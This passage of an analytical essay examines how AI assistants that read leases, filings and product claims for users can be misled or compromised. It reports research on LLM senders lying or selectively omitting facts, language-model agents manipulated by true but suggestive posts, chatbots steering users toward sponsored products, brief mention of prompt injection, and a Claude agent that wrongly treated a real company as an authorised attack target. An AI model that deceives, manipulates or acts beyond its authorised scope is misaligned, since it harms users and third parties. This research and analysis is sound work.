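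The SEC then required some companies to label every number in their statements and footnotes in XBRL, a format that software can read, but did not require them to disclose anything new. Blankespoor compared these companies with similar ones that had not adopted the labels, and found that the companies using labels put more numbers in their footnotes when the detailed labelling began. Two other ways of isolating the rule's effect gave the same result. The pattern across different types of footnote suggests that companies were responding to regulators as well as to investors and other readers.

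This is encouraging for assistants, because a tool that makes disclosures easier to use can lead senders to disclose more. But Blankespoor counted figures, and more figures do not necessarily lead to better decisions. They also make a report longer, and Liu and Liu found that a risk in a long report could stop affecting a model's advice even though the model could still retrieve it.

Companies also changed how they write. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that machine downloads of company filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. The researchers counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. They also scored how easily software could perform tasks such as separating each filing's tables from its text and extracting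 the numbers.

Cao and colleagues found that filings with more expected machine downloads were easier for machines to read. After controlling for stable differences between companies and for changes over time, they found that a one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with readability. The finding is only a correlation. Making filings easier for machines to read is harmless and probably useful to everyone.

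The evidence on tone is stronger and less reassuring. Researchers and investors used to measure a filing's tone by counting words that a Harvard psychology dictionary classed as negative. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and the list became standard in software that rates filings. After 2011, companies that expected many machine readers cut their use of words on the new list compared with companies that expected few, but they did not make the same cut in words from the Harvard dictionary. The two groups had followed parallel trends up to 2010, so it is hard to explain the change by anything other than the new list.

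Similarly, after the 2018 release of Google's BERT, a language model that processes words in context, negative sentiment as measured by the model fell more at companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI. Managers seem to adjust their voices too. In 43,462 recorded calls with investors, managers who expected more machines in the audience scored as more positive in voice-analysis software, according to Cao and colleagues. The chief executive of Man Group, an investment firm, was coached to avoid language that algorithms might pick up.

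None of this requires a false statement, but companies do it only up to a point. Those that needed to raise money avoided negative words more, while those at greater risk of being sued avoided them less. Cao and colleagues point out that if companies could improve their tone freely and without consequences, investors would quickly stop learning anything from it.

Assistants have difficulty with senders who adapt to machine readers because their training data come from before that change. A model can learn from old filings that few negative words indicate a healthy company, but those filings contain no examples of companies avoiding such words because a model counts them. An assistant that extracts a debt or a deadline is less easily influenced by word choice than one that rates tone. Tone can still affect its output, however, as when the GPT-4o privacy assistant repeated the soothing language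 of the policies it was explaining.

### When cheaper checking leads to less disclosure

Some assistants could look up information the sender hasn't disclosed, such as a landlord's past disputes or a used car's accident record. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) shows that making this kind of checking easier can lead a sender to disclose less. In some cases, every type of listener ends up less informed and worse off.

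In their model, a seller chooses a public test of his product, much as the prosecutor chose an investigation, and pays more for a more informative test. Each buyer sees the result and then decides whether to pay for a check that always reveals the truth. Checking costs some buyers more than others.

Suppose 100 buyers each consider a different product, and 10 of the products are good. A buyer purchases her product if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. She loses $100 if she buys a bad product or passes up a good one, and the seller earns $100 from each sale. At first, the cost of a check is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Then the seller's best option is a test that passes all 10 good products and 10 of the 90 bad ones. Running it on all 100 products costs him $1,000.

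A buyer whose product passes knows it has a 50 percent chance of being good, so a check is worth $50 to her. Ten of these 20 buyers check because it costs them less than that, and on average five of them find a good product and buy it. The other 10 buy without checking. The seller makes 15 sales and has $500 left after paying for the test.

Now suppose an assistant halves the cost of checking, so nobody pays more than $50. If the seller kept the test, all 20 buyers whose products passed would check. He would sell only the 10 good products and earn $1,000, which would cover the test but leave no profit. He does better by dropping the test and publishing nothing. Each buyer then knows only that her product has a 10 percent chance of being good, so a check is worth $10 to her. Twenty of the 100 buyers can check for less than that, and on average two of them find a good product and buy it.

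| | Checks cost up to $100 | Checks cost up to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Products that pass the seller's test | 20 | No test |
| Buyers who check | 10 | 20 |
| Buyers who end up certain | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions | 5 | 8 |
| Average loss per buyer, including checks | $7.50 | $9.00 |
| Seller's earnings after paying for the test | $500 | $200 |

Far fewer buyers know the truth about their product, even though twice as many check. Before, 80 of them had learned from the test, for free, that their product was bad. Their own checks don't replace it, because most buyers with no public information find that a check isn't worth the money, even at the lower price. The assistant would look like a success if it were judged by how often people used it.

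The seller also loses in this example, and he can't avoid the loss by keeping the test. In other cases, a seller who publishes little or nothing can make more sales when checking becomes easier, because more of the buyers who would have turned him down find out that the product is good.

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that both sides lose under fairly specific conditions. Let *p* be the share of good products. Let the highest cost of a check be $100/*r*, so that a larger *r* means cheaper checks. The seller's cost of informing each buyer is $100 × κ × the variance of the posteriors that the test produces, so κ measures how expensive information is to provide. Everyone loses when *p* is below 0.5, *r* rises to 2 or very close to it, and

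2 < κ < 4(1 − *p*) and 4*p* < *r* < 4 − κ,

where *r* is the value before checks become cheaper. The example has *p* = 0.1, κ = 2.5 and *r* rising from 1 to 2. All buyers must also need roughly the same probability before they purchase, checks must be perfect, and their costs must be spread evenly. The losses are averages over the costs that a type of buyer might face, so a buyer who can check for almost nothing will hardly be affected.

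Outside these conditions, cheaper checks can help buyers instead. If providing information cost the seller a fifth as much (κ = 0.5), he would respond to cheaper checks by keeping the test and making it stricter, so that fewer buyers would check and change their minds. A product that passed would have a 63 percent chance of being good instead of 50 percent, and the average buyer's loss would fall from $7.50 to about $3.70. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their result with a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes, in which providing information costs the sender nothing and cheaper checking never harms a listener who faces this kind of yes-or-no decision.

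Buyers' preferences also matter. If the probability they require before buying is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the sales that checking creates equal the sales it prevents. A seller who has to pay for information then publishes nothing, whatever checks cost.

Sharing findings may get around the problem. Buyers have less reason to check when they may learn what others found, but if each finding has a fixed chance of reaching everyone, a very large audience ends up almost fully informed with little effort, even though the seller eventually publishes nothing. A service that published what its users' assistants discovered could therefore protect people better than assistants that report only to their own users. This depends on findings reaching the whole audience, and the result could change if each check required a minimum effort.

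The model and Blankespoor's finding concern different tools, so they need not conflict. XBRL labels made a company's own disclosures easier to use, which raised the reward for disclosing. The checks in the model work without any disclosure, so they partly replace it. An assistant that summarises leases is closer to the labels, and one that investigates landlords is closer to the checks. Lukyanov and Safaryan's result is a theorem about a simple market, and they have no data on how often its conditions hold in real markets. I expect most contract assistants to be closer to the labels, which encouraged disclosure.

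### From inventing facts to leaving them out

When the sender is an AI system, researchers can vary what the listener can check and observe how the sender's strategy changes. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game for this purpose called MixTalk. One language model plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It is given 12 or 24 facts about its case, and the listener can check half of them. It chooses which facts to state, and it may lie. A second model, the listener, reads the message, makes a limited number of checks and estimates every fact, including those the sender left out.

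The sender does best when the listener overestimates some of the facts and gets others right. Each claim slightly lowers the sender's score, and if a conclusive check exposes a lie, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. The listener scores points for accuracy and loses points for its checks.

Mahmud and colleagues tested how checking affects the sender by having one pair of models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the listener, play under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the listener couldn't check anything, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the listener automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped inventing things but disclosed only favourable facts.

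The listener's estimates were most accurate under this last set of rules and least accurate when it couldn't check anything. Checking therefore still helped, at least for this pair, even though the sender had shifted to omission. But an assistant tuned to catch false claims would have found few of them, and would instead have needed to interpret what the sender left out.

In the main tournament, which paired five models with each other in both roles, the listeners were not very good at sceptical inference. In the version with 24 facts, all five senders left out about half of the facts or more, weighted by importance. Three of the listeners (Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini) estimated the missing facts at about their ordinary average, so they made almost no use of the omissions as evidence. Some of that restraint was reasonable, because a sender who is penalised for every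 claim has an innocent reason to omit some. But it also meant that a sender would usually lose little by hiding a bad fact.

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok as a listener. They worked out which claims the tournament's most successful listeners had checked and how much those listeners had spent on checks, then added this to Grok's instructions. In the version with 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7 percent and its overall score rose by 6.5 percent. However, the improved listener read messages that senders had written for the earlier listeners, so the senders had no chance to respond to the change. The result therefore has the same weakness as the lease assistant's 90 percent.

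The game also excluded prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions for the AI system that reads it, such as hidden text telling the system to approve an application.

### True posts that mislead the assistant

A sender can also mislead the assistant itself with true statements. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* draws the correct conclusion from what she sees, but an assistant may fill a gap between two true statements with a guess and then treat the guess as something it has read.

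Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, an AI system selected true information and arranged it into a series of short posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as a fact. Language models acting as personal analysts then read the posts and gave their accounts of what had happened. The researchers showed them the rumour only afterwards and asked whether the posts supported it.

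One rumour concerned the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. The model inferred with 92 percent confidence that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order in which people died. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model inferred that there were 13 hostages.

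Hu and colleagues tested 14 models, and 12 of them accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. For two-thirds of the model-event pairs, at least half of all runs ended with the model accepting the rumour after reporting confidence of 80 percent or more.

Adding more readers did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When a separate judge model read the posts along with the five reports, it accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent. Voting corrects mistakes that people or models make independently, but these copies had all read the same posts and tended to fill the gaps in the same way. A tenant who put the same lease through five copies of one assistant would have a similar problem. Asking for more reasoning may not help either, since instructions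 to think step by step raised the acceptance rate in two small models that Hu and colleagues tested.

These figures don't measure how often the posts led the models to accept something false. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, and a model might have accepted a rumour because it had learned about the event in training. The models also had to answer true or false, with no "unsure" option. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the leading models of late 2026, which may be more careful. Still, the models were supposed to judge whether the posts supported the rumour, and they regularly answered true when the posts did not support it.

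This can happen without anyone trying to mislead the model. Hu and colleagues cite a case reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise decided that a real company was one of its authorised targets. The agent correctly observed that the company's name resembled the fictional target's and that it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but neither fact made the company an authorised target.

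### Checking for direct support

An assistant that tries to protect itself by looking for posts with an unusually large effect on its opinion may also flag good evidence. Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post changed a model's verdict from true to something else in 15.5 percent of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.8 percent when they removed another post at random. But in artificial cases where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded to sound arguments in much the same way as to misleading ones.

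They therefore designed a check based on support rather than influence. A separate model reads each post and judges whether it would, if accurate, establish the conclusion or only make it more plausible. If the posts as a whole push strongly towards a conclusion but no single post establishes it, the check warns the assistant. For the police officer, a post stating that he was the first person killed would count as direct support, but one stating that he was there at the start would not.

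The warning appeared for 91.1 percent of the misleading feeds and for only 4.4 percent of feeds that presented ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order. Hu and colleagues then measured whether the warning improved four models' decisions on 158 rumours and 80 true claims. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points in feeds with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in feeds that the researchers had regenerated with fictional names to make the events harder to recognise.

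Part of these gains may come from greater caution. Only the models that received warnings could answer "uncertain", and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a model that never accepted a claim would have been right 66.4 percent of the time. With the check, the four models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 percent on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower with the original names. The check clearly improved on the models' unaided judgement, but they scored at most about 10 points higher than a model that accepted nothing.

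A check this cautious also fails to confirm many true claims. When Hu and colleagues presented true claims in the same suggestive style as the rumours, the check found direct support for only 38.8 percent of them. Some correct conclusions need several pieces of evidence. Two altitude readings can show that a plane was descending rapidly, although neither shows it alone. Similarly, a tenant may need to read two clauses of her lease together to see that she has to pay for structural repairs. A check that looked at one clause at a time would find no direct support for that conclusion, and her assistant should tell her so.

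Hu and colleagues propose, but have not built, a version of the check that lists each premise a conclusion needs, links it to its source and tests the steps between them. Until someone builds it, a warning is more useful as a reason to look again than as a verdict. An assistant could tell the tenant which parts of its answer the lease states and which it inferred, so that she could check the inferred parts herself or ask the landlord about them.

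The experiment also used feeds that nobody had adapted to the check. A sender who knew about the check could add a post that states the false conclusion outright. The check would accept the post because it doesn't test accuracy. Models are also vulnerable to invented evidence, which *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found raised their belief in false claims by an average of 93 percent. But a sender who added such a post would be telling a lie, which a fact-checker can disprove and a court can punish.

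## Whose interests the assistant serves

A tenant uses an assistant because her landlord knows more than she does and chooses what to tell her. But the assistant also has information she doesn't, because it has read the lease and she hasn't, and it also selects what to tell her. If it serves someone else's interests, she has the same problem with it that she had with the landlord. She could use a second assistant to check the first, but then she would have to trust the second one too.

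How much this regress matters depends on how often assistants are captured. Suppose again that 30 percent of leases are harmful. Suppose also that a loyal assistant never makes a mistake, a captured one calls every lease clean, and the tenant can't tell which kind she has. If 90 percent of assistants are loyal, then out of 1,000 leases, all 700 harmless ones get a clean report, and so do 30 of the 300 harmful ones. The risk that a lease with a clean report is harmful is therefore 30/730, or 4.1 percent. If only half of assistants are loyal, 150 harmful leases get a clean report, and the risk rises to 150/850, or 17.6 percent.

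More generally, let *c* be the chance that every assistant she consults is captured. If they all report that the lease is clean, the risk is

0.3*c* / (0.7 + 0.3*c*).

| Assistants consulted | *c* | Risk after only clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| One, loyal 90% of the time | 10% | 4.1% |
| One, loyal 50% of the time | 50% | 17.6% |
| Two independent ones, each loyal 50% of the time | 25% | 9.7% |
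| Two that are always loyal or captured together | 50% | 17.6% |

A tenant who wants to be 90 percent sure that the lease is harmless needs *c* to be at most 26 percent. Two independent assistants only just bring it that low. If the chance that the same company controls both is more than about 4 percent, she shouldn't sign.

In this example, the tenant can believe any warning, because only a loyal assistant would give one. She can often check a warning herself, as with a critic's flags, so the regress mainly undermines trust in clean reports.

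A real captured assistant would probably be subtler than the one in the example. It could warn accurately about most landlords and keep quiet only about those who pay it, so a tenant who tried it on a few leases would be impressed. Yachbes and Tardos showed that a listener with a single misaligned adviser can end up no better off than if she had ignored the advice.

Still, the tenant can choose among assistants, while only one landlord can let her the flat she wants. The assistant's provider also serves many tenants, so it could lose a lot of business if someone showed that the assistant was working against them. Using an assistant helps her if she has better reasons to trust it than to trust the landlord.

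### Who pays for the assistant

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products during a realistic shopping task. Fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect. In another experiment they cite, people who recognised that the assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted option.

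These results are discouraging because disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. Their own experiment with warnings was also discouraging. Of the five tactics, participants most often followed suggestions that came with flattery (77 percent), but flagged only 4 percent of those messages. People who trusted AI more also followed more of the steered suggestions, although the correlation was weak.

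People follow chatbots on serious matters too, though they may be more careful with a lease than with a holiday or a small purchase. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. For high-stakes recommendations, the figure was above 60 percent.

Providers of assistants have begun to take money from advertisers. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers for some users, and promised that the adverts would not influence the answers. Anthropic said the following month that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of adverts. An advert below an answer is much less worrying than a sponsored answer, because the user can see where the advice ends. But she can't verify that the answer is independent, and the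 provider now earns more if she buys something.

A provider can also have a conflict of interest when no advertiser is involved. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a test that found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. One pattern it tests for is brand bias, where a model disproportionately favours particular products or services.

The conflict is most direct when one company supplies both the sender and the assistant. Amazon, for example, runs a store, sells its own goods there and offers shoppers its own AI assistant. That assistant can give a pushchair's weight accurately, but Amazon has little reason to have it mention that another shop sells the same pushchair for less.

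An assistant can serve its user even when the same company made the model it warns about. In the main warden experiment, Google had made both the manipulator and the warden that warned people about it, and the warnings still protected people. However, the researchers had written the warden's instructions. If the manipulator's owner had written them, the owner could have told the warden to overlook certain tactics.

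### When assistants share the same faults

Two assistants can fail in the same way even if no outside interest has captured them, because different companies may build their assistants on the same underlying model or train separate models on much the same text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

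Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Models that graded other models' work also favoured those similar to themselves, so an assistant might be too lenient towards a sender's AI that is similar to it.

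Five copies of one model voted to accept most of Hu and colleagues' rumours, which is an extreme case. None of these studies measured how often the leading assistants of late 2026 miss the same clauses in a lease. But if the trend has continued, better models will not make second opinions more independent.

The tenant's risk can be much higher when both assistants miss the same harmful leases. Suppose two loyal assistants each miss 10 percent of harmful leases. If their misses are independent, a lease that both assistants pass has a 0.4 percent chance of being harmful. If the second assistant misses half of the harmful leases that the first one misses, the chance is 2.1 percent, about five times as high. It would be higher still if the landlord reworded the harmful clause until one assistant missed it, because the other would then be more likely to miss it too.

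### How competition can replace loyalty

The tenant may not need a loyal assistant. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that several biased assistants can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly loyal one, provided their biases differ in the right way. In their model, each provider cares about what the user ends up doing, whereas in debate, which also sets AI systems against each other, each system's goal is to have the judge declare it the winner.

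Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the user when the true state of the world is *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for the provider of assistant *i*. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *b*, such that for every action and every state

| *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *b* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε.

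So some weighted average of the providers' interests must match the user's, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own manufacturer and its own AI system. Each system values the patient's benefit but adds 0.3 for its sponsor's drug. For one patient, the values might be:

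| Drug | Benefit to patient | Value to system A | Value to system B | Value to system C | Average of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Drug A is best for the patient, but systems B and C each favor their own sponsor's drug. The average of the three is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1, so with equal weights and *b* = −0.1, the condition holds exactly and ε is zero. The biases cancel because when one company wins a prescription, the others lose it.

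They stop cancelling if an option has no sponsor. Suppose an unbranded generic drug would give the patient a benefit of 0.65. It is the best choice, but the systems' average for it is also 0.65, which is below their average for drug A. The smallest possible ε is now 0.05.

Adding more assistants doesn't help if they are all biased in the same direction. If every lease assistant's provider earns a fee worth 0.3 whenever a tenant signs, ε is 0.15 whether there are two assistants or two hundred.

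### Three guarantees

The proofs assume a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own system. Any provider could change its system to tell the doctor everything, and the doctor would then prescribe the best drug, whichever provider made the change. Since no provider would gain from this change, each must do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the doctor were fully informed.

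The same must then be true of the weighted average of the providers' interests. That average matches the patient's interests to within ε in both situations, so the patient can lose at most 2ε compared with full information. In the example with three sponsored drugs and no generic, the patient loses nothing.

The first of the three results applies this argument to a user who consults every system, knows how each one behaves and draws the right conclusions. If a single perfectly aligned system could tell her enough to identify her best action, then in every equilibrium she comes within 2ε of how well she would do with that system.

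The second result is for a less calculating user. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good she currently thinks each action is. At the end, she chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × its estimated value),

so better actions are more likely but not certain. The larger λ is, the more reliably she picks the best one. This randomness costs her at most ln(number of actions)/λ, which is 0.022 for three actions and a λ of 50. A perfectly aligned system would only have to teach her roughly how good each action is. One way to ensure this is for her information and the systems' information to overlap, in the sense that having one makes the other less useful.

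The guarantee for this user is weak in practice because its error terms shrink extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. Even with two actions and an ε of zero, the published formula guarantees that she loses less than half the scale only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. Real conversations may work far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

In the third result, the user evaluates all the systems and uses only the one that serves her best. She again comes within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her, and this time Collina and colleagues need no assumption about how much she could learn from such a system. If every system on offer left her more than 2ε short, any provider could get her to switch by offering a perfectly aligned one. At least one provider would gain from doing so, because the user's interests are close to an average of the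 providers' interests.

This third version is probably the most useful for a tenant. She couldn't evaluate every lease assistant herself, but a consumer organisation could, and then she would only need to use the best one.

### Whether real assistants meet the conditions

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of biased systems can match a user's preferences better than any one of them. They reworded a prompt to make 100 versions of an AI judge, had each rate 1,000 moral scenarios, and compared the ratings with those from the original prompt. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. When they used the same method to match people's average film ratings, the error was about 71 percent lower. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than the best single model did.

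These results support the idea but don't establish that the condition holds. In the moral test, the same model produced both the target ratings and all 100 imitations, so the test would not have revealed a fault in that model. The tests also measured average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error for any action and state. A mixture could be close on nearly every film but badly wrong on a few.

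The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six systems. The user never did worse than the theory allows, and in most cases going from one system to two helped her considerably.

The theorems assume that the user knows how each system will behave. Collina and colleagues argue that this is fairly realistic because a developer fixes a model's weights before releasing it, and users learn from experience how it behaves. They expect the assumption to become less realistic as AI agents retain more from one conversation to the next. The assumption is also doubtful for a tenant who consults an assistant once every few years, because the provider may have updated it several times in between.

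They also assume an equilibrium, which requires each provider to take its rivals into account. In another of their examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have interests that add up exactly to the judge's. Of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. Each lawyer chooses what to reveal as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer's evidence points to innocence for all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting these 60 defendants, and acquits them all.

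She decides 60 of the 90 cases correctly, as many as if she had convicted everyone without listening. If the lawyers had taken each other into account and reached an equilibrium, she would have decided all 90 correctly. So consulting assistants with opposing biases isn't enough for a tenant if the assistants' providers haven't adapted to each other.

Providers might not reach an equilibrium even if they try. Yachbes and Tardos cite proofs that, in general, it is computationally hard for a sender to find its best policy when competing with others, and that finding an equilibrium is hard too. Even at an equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its policy alone, companies could all do better at the user's expense by agreeing to withhold information.

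Diversity may be the hardest condition to meet. Collina and colleagues consider developers who all aim at the user's interests but miss in random, independent ways. The condition then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of systems *k* satisfies

*k* > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²).

With 10 actions, 10 states, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5 percent, this takes 415 systems. Fewer might be enough, since the formula is a worst-case bound, but it assumes the systems' errors are independent. The research on correlated errors suggests they are not, and adding more systems doesn't remove a bias they all share from the average.

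Competition therefore works well against disloyalty that comes from sponsors who want customers to choose different products. It does much less against an interest that the whole industry shares, such as getting people to sign or buy something, or against a fault that most models have picked up from similar training.

### Duties, audits and models the user controls

The law could also make providers more loyal. Lawyers and trustees already owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve, which restricts them from profiting at those people's expense. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. It would forbid the companies to design digital tools that conflict with those people's best interests.

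Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company funded by targeted advertising would have divided loyalties, because its directors also owe duties to its shareholders. The same objection applies to an assistant whose provider earns money from the senders it examines. For an assistant used by tenants, a ban on payments from landlords would be easier to enforce than a general duty to act in tenants' best interests, because an investigator could look for the payments in the provider's accounts.

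Even a rule that made only most assistants loyal would greatly reduce the risk after a clean report.

An auditor could test for disloyalty directly by submitting leases with known harmful clauses, but a captured assistant may protect only a few landlords. If it keeps quiet about one harmful lease in 20, an audit of 20 randomly chosen leases has a 36 percent chance of missing this, and an audit of 60 still has about a 5 percent chance. Submitting the same lease under several landlords' names, including landlords with a financial link to the provider, and comparing the responses would be more efficient. The provider must not be able to recognise the tests, or the assistant could behave well only for the auditor.

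Auditing a whole market is harder. Collina and colleagues leave open how to check whether a set of existing models meets their condition, and what incentives would lead companies to aim for it.

A user could also run the assistant herself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their manipulation detector from nine *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. They see this as a step towards running the detector on the user's own device, so she wouldn't have to send private conversations to another company. A downloaded model also doesn't change until she replaces it, so an auditor can test exactly the version she uses. Collina and colleagues' theorems require the user to know how her assistant behaves, and such testing would help with that.

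A model that runs on her own device will usually be weaker than the best commercial models, but the warden simulations suggest that weak models can still provide much of the protection against manipulation. The larger problem is that she can download a model and still not know what its training taught it to favour. If most tenants chose the same popular open model, its faults would also affect all of them.

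### Bringing an assistant to someone else's platform

An assistant that serves its user's interests is little use on a website that blocks it. The main American test of whether websites can block assistants is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user.

According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Perplexity's shopping agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to the company's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order that kept the agent out of its customers' accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

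The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on August 4. It held that the assistant is a tool and that its user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

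The ruling doesn't give users a general right to bring an assistant. It concerned a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. It also depended on the Comet browser running on the user's own machine, so an agent that visits a website from its provider's servers may not get the same protection. Rijo points out that Amazon can still set rules for its website through its terms of service.

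*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

The previous evening, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who used Muse on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

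Some of Amazon's objections are reasonable if they are accurate. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages and show people products without considering their history. That objection is weaker from the shopper's point of view, because she might want an independent assistant to avoid that personalisation.

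A platform could deal with the security problems without banning agents by requiring them to identify themselves and keep passwords safe. But identification has a drawback for the user, since a seller that knows which shoppers have an assistant can show them different offers.

If Amazon blocks every outside agent, its customers will have only Amazon's own assistant inside the store, and no competition to correct its bias. Letting in Meta's Muse would not give them a loyal assistant either, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. But Meta's interests differ from Amazon's, and on Collina and colleagues' account, that difference could help them.

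A tenant who only wants help reading her lease is less exposed to this problem. Once she has a copy, she can give it to any assistant, or to a model on her own computer, and the landlord's website can't block this. She would need the landlord's permission, or a legal right, only if the assistant had to log in to his website to search the repair records or negotiate for her.
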